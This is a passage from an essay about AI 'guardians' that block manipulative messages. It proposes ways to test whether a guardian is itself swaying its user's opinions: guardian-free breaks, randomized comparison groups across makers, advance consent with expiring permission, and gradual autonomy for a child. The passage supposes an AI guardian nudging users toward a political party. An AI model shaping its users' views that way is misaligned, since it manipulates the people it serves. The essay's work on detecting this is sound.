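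Throwing out every opinion that a guardian has influenced would be too strict. Most citizens of democracies learned to value democracy in schools that democracies run, and we don't think their votes are worthless. A more reasonable test is whether people have had a real chance to hear the case against their guardians and act on it. There are at least three ways to give them that chance.

The simplest check is to have regular periods without a guardian. The Norwegian trial's design, with tests before, during and after the use of AI, would show whether owners were losing their skills. A day off would be too short, because Rani and colleagues found the biggest drop straight after people had used the chatbot, so a test that day would mostly measure that drop rather than their settled ability. A month would be better, but the woman with 200 messages a day would receive only about six manipulative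 ones. She would also need practice messages, and should keep her payment limits on during the break. These breaks would reveal less about her opinions, since people who turned off X's algorithm kept the views they had formed under it.

Comparison groups could help show whether guardians change their users' opinions. A provider could give guardians to a random half of applicants and make the others wait two years. But swindlers who can't reach the first half will spend more time on the second, so the guardians would look more effective than they are. The people without guardians would also have spent two years exposed to manipulators, so if the two halves came to disagree about politics, nobody could tell which had been misled. Randomly assigning people guardians from several makers would reveal more. If only one maker's users drifted towards a particular party, there would be reason to suspect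 that its guardian had influenced them.

A person can also consent before the guardian has influenced her. She could write down what it may block, when its permission runs out and who should review it. Her judgement might still be poor, because she can't foresee everything and another manipulator may already have reached her. Her old instructions also shouldn't trap her if she later changes her mind for good reasons. She would do better to settle in advance how she will decide, and leave the decision itself open. For example, the guardian's permission could lapse every two years unless she renewed it after spending a month without the guardian and talking with someone she had named at the start.

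Vera couldn't have agreed to any of this at five. Her parents would have had to decide for her, as they did about her school, but that doesn't entitle them to decide for her as an adult. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who thinks parents should dominate their children as little as good care allows. A guardian could follow the same rule by showing a twelve-year-old what it had blocked and letting a sixteen-year-old choose most of the settings. If it switched itself off on her eighteenth birthday and stayed off for a year unless she was in serious danger, Vera would know something about life without it before she voted.
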